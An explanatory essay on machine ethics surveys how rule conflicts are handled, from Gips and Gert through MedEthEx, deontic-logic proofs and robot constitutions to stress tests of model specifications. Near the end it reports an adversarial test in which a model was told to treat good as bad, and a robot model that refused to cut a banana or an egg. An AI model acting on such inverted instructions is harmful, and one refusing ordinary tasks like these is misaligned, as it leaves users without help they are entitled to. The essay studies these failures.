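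The ideals create further conflicts because they can justify breaking a rule. Gert says everyone accepts breaking a trivial promise to help an injured person, which is very close to Ross's example. So a robot cannot simply obey the ten rules first and think about helping afterwards.

### How hopeful was Gips?

Gips compares the theories as possible foundations for a program. He sees "a tremendous problem of measurement" in consequentialism, though he grants that it might at first seem the most "scientific" theory and the easiest to implement. A robot would have to predict people's pleasure or well-being in units it could add, or at least compare. Deontological theories, he writes, "seem to offer more hope". He thinks Kant's categorical imperative might be tough to implement, but he can imagine a system like Gert's as the basis for automated ethical reasoning. He calls Gert's test for exceptions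 "reasonable but tough to implement".

The test brings back some of the measurement problem that made Gips doubt consequentialism, because the robot has to estimate and compare the harms in two imagined situations. But it doesn't have to do this for every act, because according to Gert, an act needs no moral justification unless it falls under one of the rules. A robot that promised nothing, hurt nobody and broke no law could sweep leaves without calculating anyone's well-being.

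Gert himself gave a more serious warning, although he was writing about people and not robots. Gert says that it would be "not useful, but dangerous" to provide a system that people could apply mechanically to find the correct solution to a moral problem, because some moral problems have more than one acceptable solution. He thinks that informed, impartial and rational people can disagree for four reasons:

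- They rank harms differently. A lower speed limit takes a little freedom from millions of drivers in order to save some lives, and people disagree about whether that is worth it.
- They disagree about whom morality protects, for example whether it protects animals or fetuses.
- They hold different beliefs about how people would behave if everyone knew that an act was allowed.
- They interpret a rule differently. Gert asks whether colouring one's hair counts as deception.

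Some invented numbers show how this could affect the robot. Suppose a town has 1,000 cases a year like the one with the migraine and the handrail. If everyone knows that people may break their promises in such cases, 1,000 neighbours avoid worse pain, but five more old people fall because they can no longer rely on getting their rails. Someone who considers a fall as bad as 100 of these migraines will favour letting people break such promises, since the five falls count as only 500 migraines. Someone who considers a fall as bad as 300 migraines will oppose it, since the falls then count as 1,500. They disagree even though they accept the same forecast and may both be impartial.

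This rules out a program that always finds the one right answer, but Gips asked only what could serve as the basis for an ethical reasoning system. Gert believes that the overwhelming majority of moral questions have unique answers. He sorts violations into those that all informed, impartial and rational people would publicly allow, those that none of them would, and those about which they would disagree. A robot could use the same categories. It would reject whatever nobody could publicly allow, and where the disagreement was legitimate it could ask Nora and Leon or follow the law. Gert notes that people often ask a friend for advice when morality gives no single answer, and that societies leave the important cases to politics and law. He adds that a vote is a fair way to choose between acceptable options but cannot make an unacceptable one acceptable.

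The robot would still need good judgement to tell which category a case belonged to. Its designers would also have to be careful with any ranking of harms they built into it. Someone who considers a fall as bad as 300 migraines is taking a side on a question about which others may reasonably disagree. If the thousands of robots Gips imagined all used that ranking, the people living with them might never have had a say in it.

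## Have later systems solved the problem of conflicting rules?

Later systems have settled conflicts in a few narrow types of cases, but only where people had already decided which duty should take priority. Conflicts remain in broader sets of rules, including those that companies now write for language models and robots.

### Learning the balance from cases

Ross left the balancing of duties to judgement, and Rawls complained that this was half a theory. In *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006) tried to use machine learning to supply the missing method for balancing duties. They do not cite Gips, but they worked on the problem he had identified. They had already written a program called Jeremy that applies Bentham's utilitarianism. The user estimates how much pleasure or displeasure an act would bring each person, and the program multiplies each estimate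 by its likelihood and adds up the results. They moved on from this approach because such a sum can favour killing one person to save five.

Their next program, MedEthEx, advises on a single medical dilemma. A competent adult has refused a treatment, and a health worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. Three prima facie duties apply:

- **Nonmaleficence** is the duty to avoid harm.
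- **Beneficence** is the duty to do good, which here means improving the patient's quality of life.
- **Respect for autonomy** is the duty to let patients decide for themselves. A decision is fully autonomous only if the patient understands the situation and is free from outside pressure and from inner constraints such as pain or irrational fear.

Each action gets a score for each duty, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for the greatest satisfaction. An action scores −2 on nonmaleficence if it will probably lead to severe harm that the health worker could have prevented, and +2 if it will probably prevent severe harm. Trying again always scores −1 on autonomy, while accepting the refusal scores +2 if the decision is fully autonomous and +1 if it is not. The program subtracts one action's scores from the other's and uses the three differences to decide which action is better.

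The team had the program work out the rule for making that decision from examples. They gave it four refusals with agreed answers, and the same four with the actions swapped as examples of wrong answers. The program then looked for conditions that fitted every right answer and no wrong one. The differences below are the agreed action's scores minus the other action's, in the order nonmaleficence, beneficence, autonomy.

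| Training case | Agreed answer | Differences | Conditions learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man with a deadly infection refuses an antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs | Accept | −4, −4, +3 | Autonomy at least +3 |
| A patient believes false rumours about a drug that would only ease the symptoms of a virus | Accept | 0, −2, +2 | Nonmaleficence at least −1, beneficence at least −3, autonomy at least −1 |
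| A man with incurable cancer refuses chemotherapy because he has convinced himself that he is healthy | Try again | +2, +2, −2 | Nonmaleficence at least +1, autonomy at least −2 |
| A depressed man refuses simple surgery on a large facial growth that has damaged his career and social life | Try again | 0, +4, −2 | Beneficence at least +3, autonomy at least −2 |

An action is preferable if its differences meet all the conditions in any one row. This means that a health worker should challenge a refusal that is not fully autonomous if accepting it would lead to any harm or to a large loss of benefit.

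In an invented case, Tom refuses an injection against blood clots because he is terrified of needles, so his refusal is not fully autonomous. His doctor expects some harm without the injection but no change in his quality of life. Trying again scores +1, 0, −1 and accepting his refusal scores −1, 0, +1. The differences in favour of trying again are +2, 0, −2, which meet the conditions learned from the chemotherapy case, so the doctor should try again. If Tom were not afraid and had thought it through, accepting his refusal would score +2 on autonomy. The differences in favour of accepting would then be −2, 0, +3, and the doctor should let him refuse.

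With these scores, a weighted sum like the one Gips described could not give all the agreed answers. Let a, b and c be positive weights for nonmaleficence, beneficence and autonomy. Accepting the refusal of the antibiotic requires 3c > 4a + 4b. Trying again with the cancer patient requires 2a + 2b > 2c, or 4a + 4b > 4c. Both can't hold, because 3c would have to be greater than 4c. Weights of 1.1, 0.6 and 1 would work if accepting a fully autonomous refusal scored +6 instead of +2, but someone would have to justify that score. Anderson and colleagues chose a learning method that does not assume fixed weights.

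The dilemma has 18 possible cases, which combine three levels of harm, three levels of benefit and two degrees of autonomy. In the nine cases where the refusal is fully autonomous, the answer is always to accept it, even if the patient will die. So the program learned something close to a strict ranking with full autonomy at the top, and it balances harm and benefit only when the refusal is not fully autonomous.

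The learned rule also gave the agreed answer in the 14 cases that the team had not used for training. This test is weaker than it sounds, because 12 of the 14 answers follow from the training cases by common sense. If a doctor should accept a refusal that will kill the patient, she should also accept an equally autonomous one that will do less damage. Only the other two cases required the program to go further. In both, the patient's refusal is not fully autonomous and would lead to harm but no loss of benefit, as in the first version of Tom's case.

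The program handles one dilemma with two possible actions, and it cannot resolve a conflict unless someone has already resolved similar ones. The team took its answers from the bioethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock and from its own ethicist, whose views, it said, reflected a general consensus. Where experts disagree, the team proposed leaving the decision to the user.

### The objection to relying on intuition

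Hooker and Kim, in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, object that an expert's intuition is not an argument. Irrelevant details can sway people's moral intuitions, and a machine may have to act even when ethicists disagree, since "not making a choice is itself a choice". Their evidence about experts was indirect, because the review they cited compared ethicists' beliefs with their behaviour. In *Taking Principles Seriously* (2021), written with Thomas Donaldson, they cite studies of ethicists' judgements themselves and report that these are as open to bias as other people's.

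Hooker and Kim also think the scoring gives autonomy too little protection. In their example, a company gives false testimony that sends an innocent manager to prison, which pleases the media and raises the share price. If 10,000 people each gain one unit, they argue, the violation of the manager's autonomy must score −10,001 to outweigh the benefit, but with one shareholder −2 would be enough. MedEthEx does not add up benefits in this way, and its scores range only from −2 to +2. But this limit means that a large benefit to one person and a large benefit to 10,000 people could both score +2. The training cases also involved only the patient, so they give no guidance about harming one person to benefit others.

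Hooker and Kim would replace intuition with a version of Kant's test. Under this test, someone whose reasons for stealing a watch are that he wants one and can get away with it must be able to believe that he could still get away with it if everyone with those reasons stole. He cannot believe this, because the shop would lock up its watches and hire guards, so the theft is wrong. A program needs facts about shops to apply this test, and Kim and colleagues would use machine learning to supply those facts but not the ethical principles.

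The answer depends on how the program describes the reasons. An ambulance driver who uses the siren to reach a meeting might pass if the program describes his reasons only as having to meet his boss and being in heavy traffic, since few drivers would ever be in that position. Hooker and Kim therefore require the most general description that still fits the agent's reasoning. If the driver would also use the siren to collect his children on time, his real reason is that he is in a hurry, and he fails the test. A robot's builders would have to decide how general its reasons are, much as a robot using Gert's procedure has to choose the morally relevant features of a case.

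### Proving that an act is permissible

Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006), in *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots*, proposed a method that relies on proof instead of learning from examples. A robot would perform only those actions that it can prove permissible in a deontic logic, a formal logic of obligation and permission. People choose an ethical code and translate it into the logic, along with facts about the robot's surroundings, such as the floor plan of a hospital. A program then searches for the proof.

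Their example is a hospital with two robots. One looks after a patient on life support and could switch it off to provide organs for five other people. The other looks after a patient in severe pain and could delay an expensive drug to save money. In the best outcome, the first patient stays on life support and the second gets the drug. The program checks whether this outcome follows from each of four codes, assuming the robots meet their obligations.

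| What the code requires | Does the best outcome follow? |
|---|---|
| Switch off the life support | No |
| Switch off the life support and delay the drug | No |
| Do not delay the drug | No |
| Do not delay the drug and do not switch off the life support | Yes |

The code that only forbids delaying the drug fails because it leaves the life support unprotected. A designer could easily miss a gap like that in a longer code. A proof also covers every situation that fits its assumptions, including ones that a thousand trials could miss.

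The guarantee depends on the quality of the code and of the description of the world. The program shows that one code leads to the best outcome, but people had already decided which outcome was best. A utilitarian hospital that ranked the outcomes differently could use the same method to certify a robot that switches off the life support. Bringsjord and colleagues accept this and express no preference between ethical theories.

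They do not settle conflicts within a code either. Their robots must perform every obligatory action "subject to ties and conflicts among available actions". If the logic does not produce a decision, the robot stops and waits for a team of people to make one. This is sensible if waiting is harmless, but a robot that stops while bringing a painkiller delays the drug.

An outright contradiction is worse. Suppose a code requires the robot both to keep the patient on life support and to free her organs. In standard deontic logic, nothing can be both obligatory and forbidden, so the code contradicts itself. As in the conflict over Nora's handrail, the robot could then prove anything, including that every act was permissible.

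Even sensible rules can conflict once somebody has broken one of them. Bringsjord and colleagues give a version of a puzzle by the philosopher Roderick Chisholm. A surgeon ought to perform a lifesaving operation, and it ought to be that if he operates, he tells the patient beforehand. If he is not going to operate, he ought not to tell the patient that he will. The surgeon does not operate, so standard deontic logic implies both that he ought to tell the patient he will and that he ought not to. Other logics avoid this result, and the team was trying to adapt them for robots that work with fallible people.

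Translating a code into logic does not make its words clear. Bringsjord and colleagues sketch part of Asimov's First Law as a formula under which a robot ought to prevent any state of affairs that would injure a human. The formula does not define "would injure", so someone still has to decide whether hurt feelings count as injury.

### Written rules for robots

Bringsjord and colleagues did not expect machines to work directly from rules in English for the foreseeable future. Roboticists raised the same concern about Asimov's laws in 2009: "they are in English – how the heck do you program that?" Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) quote that remark in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, but their method uses English rules directly. They add the rules, which they call a constitution, to the start of a request to a language model and have the model judge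 whether an instruction breaks them.

The Google DeepMind team compared 339 constitutions on its ASIMOV benchmark, a set of questions about whether an instruction is undesirable. The questions draw on images of homes and offices, hospital injury reports and ethical dilemmas. The team measured how often Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model Google has long since replaced, agreed with people's answers. In a hostile version of the test, the team told the model to treat good as bad but still follow its constitution strictly.

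| Constitution | Agreement with people | Agreement in the hostile version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 85.1% | 65.1% |
| Three Laws after ten rounds of amendment | 81.5% | 54.0% |
| 128 generated rules after ten rounds of amendment | 87.7% | 80.9% |

Written rules made a large difference to a hostile model but little difference to a well-disposed one. The comparison with no constitution is rough, because without one the model had to judge whether the instruction was undesirable, which is a vaguer question than whether it broke a rule.

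The amendments added exceptions automatically. Read strictly, the First Law forbids a robot to perform lifesaving surgery, because cutting a patient injures her. A language model generates a case like this, where the rule fails, writes an amendment to deal with it, and repeats the process. Five rounds raised the average score of one set of 32 generated rules from 68.7% to 80.6%. But ten rounds lowered the average for Asimov's laws from 75.1% to 67.7%, so the amendments do not always improve the rules.

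Models can also misapply a rule. In a live demonstration, one model would not let a user cut a banana because it classed the banana as fragile. It also objected to cutting an egg, which it classed as a living thing. Sermanet and colleagues do not treat the objection to the egg as a simple mistake, since people disagree about using animals for food.

When assembling a constitution, their program leaves out any new rule that would introduce an ethical conflict. Later amendments can still create conflicts, and the team defers detecting and resolving them to future work. One generated constitution includes a rule to seek human oversight when protocols conflict. Bringsjord and colleagues' robots also do this when they have no verdict.

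*SciFi-Benchmark* (Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani, 2025), a companion benchmark, uses key decisions by robots and AI systems in 824 works of science fiction. It reports that generated constitutions raised models' agreement with human values from 79.4% to 95.8%. This high average does not measure how often a model chooses well when two of its own rules conflict.

Robots can fail even when the rules are clear. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) introduced ASIMOV-2.0, a successor benchmark that includes tests of whether models respect the limits of a particular robot body, such as how much force it may use. According to *ARC* (2026), every major model tested, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, broke such constraints at least 30% of the time when it also had to reason about physics and images. These 2025 models failed at applying a rule rather than at choosing between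 conflicting ones.

### Conflicts in a published specification

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) came closer to Gips's problem in a study of language models, *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*. They looked for requests that put two worthwhile principles in conflict. They started with 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, sampled 150,000 pairs, and had language models write requests that set the values in each pair against each other. In one request, a user wants a paragraph telling the company's board, with no caveats, that moving to the cloud will definitely save 50% on IT costs. The model can either do exactly as the user asks or give the board sound business advice.

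Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. Another model rated how far each answer favoured each of the two values, from 0 for strong opposition to 6 for strong support. The team measured disagreement by the standard deviation of the ratings for whichever value divided the models more. It counted 1.5 or more as high, which is the result when half the models score 6 and half score 3. The models disagreed widely on more than 70,000 of a varied set of 300,000 requests.

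The team then compared the answers of five OpenAI models with OpenAI's published specification for them. Three models from different companies judged each answer by majority vote. All five answers failed on 1.1% of a random sample of requests, and on 5.1% of a sample on which OpenAI's models had disagreed. Zhang and colleagues argue that if five quite different answers all break the specification, the specification itself may be at fault.

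They read such cases themselves and found contradictions in the specification. It required models to assume that users have good intentions, but it also restricted dangerous content. When a request had a plausible research use and some risk, a model would break one of these principles whether it helped or refused.

The percentages do not show how often ordinary users run into such conflicts, because the team designed every request to create one. Most of the requests still had at least one answer that the judges accepted. The judges were also unreliable, with each pair agreeing only about 70% of the time. For example, a parent asked for a home-school science course without evolution or climate change, and one of OpenAI's models wrote it. One judge passed the answer because it contained nothing false, while another failed it for leaving out established science. The specification did not settle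 which judge was right, and people could disagree about it too.

Language models have therefore made part of Gips's problem easier. A model can interpret "do not cause pain" as covering a headache and suggest that the neighbour go out for twenty minutes, without a programmer defining any of those words. It still needs a way to determine whether the promise or the headache matters more. According to *Mind the Gap* (2026), when a specification does not settle such a question, the people who rate answers and the training process that uses their ratings have to settle it instead.

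Zhang and colleagues found that, where the guidance was ambiguous, Claude models tended to put ethical responsibility first, Gemini models stressed emotional depth, and OpenAI's models and Grok favoured efficiency. They suggest using such disagreements to find where a specification needs a clearer definition or another example. OpenAI could add an example to show models how to answer requests about risky research, but it would first have to decide whether they should help.
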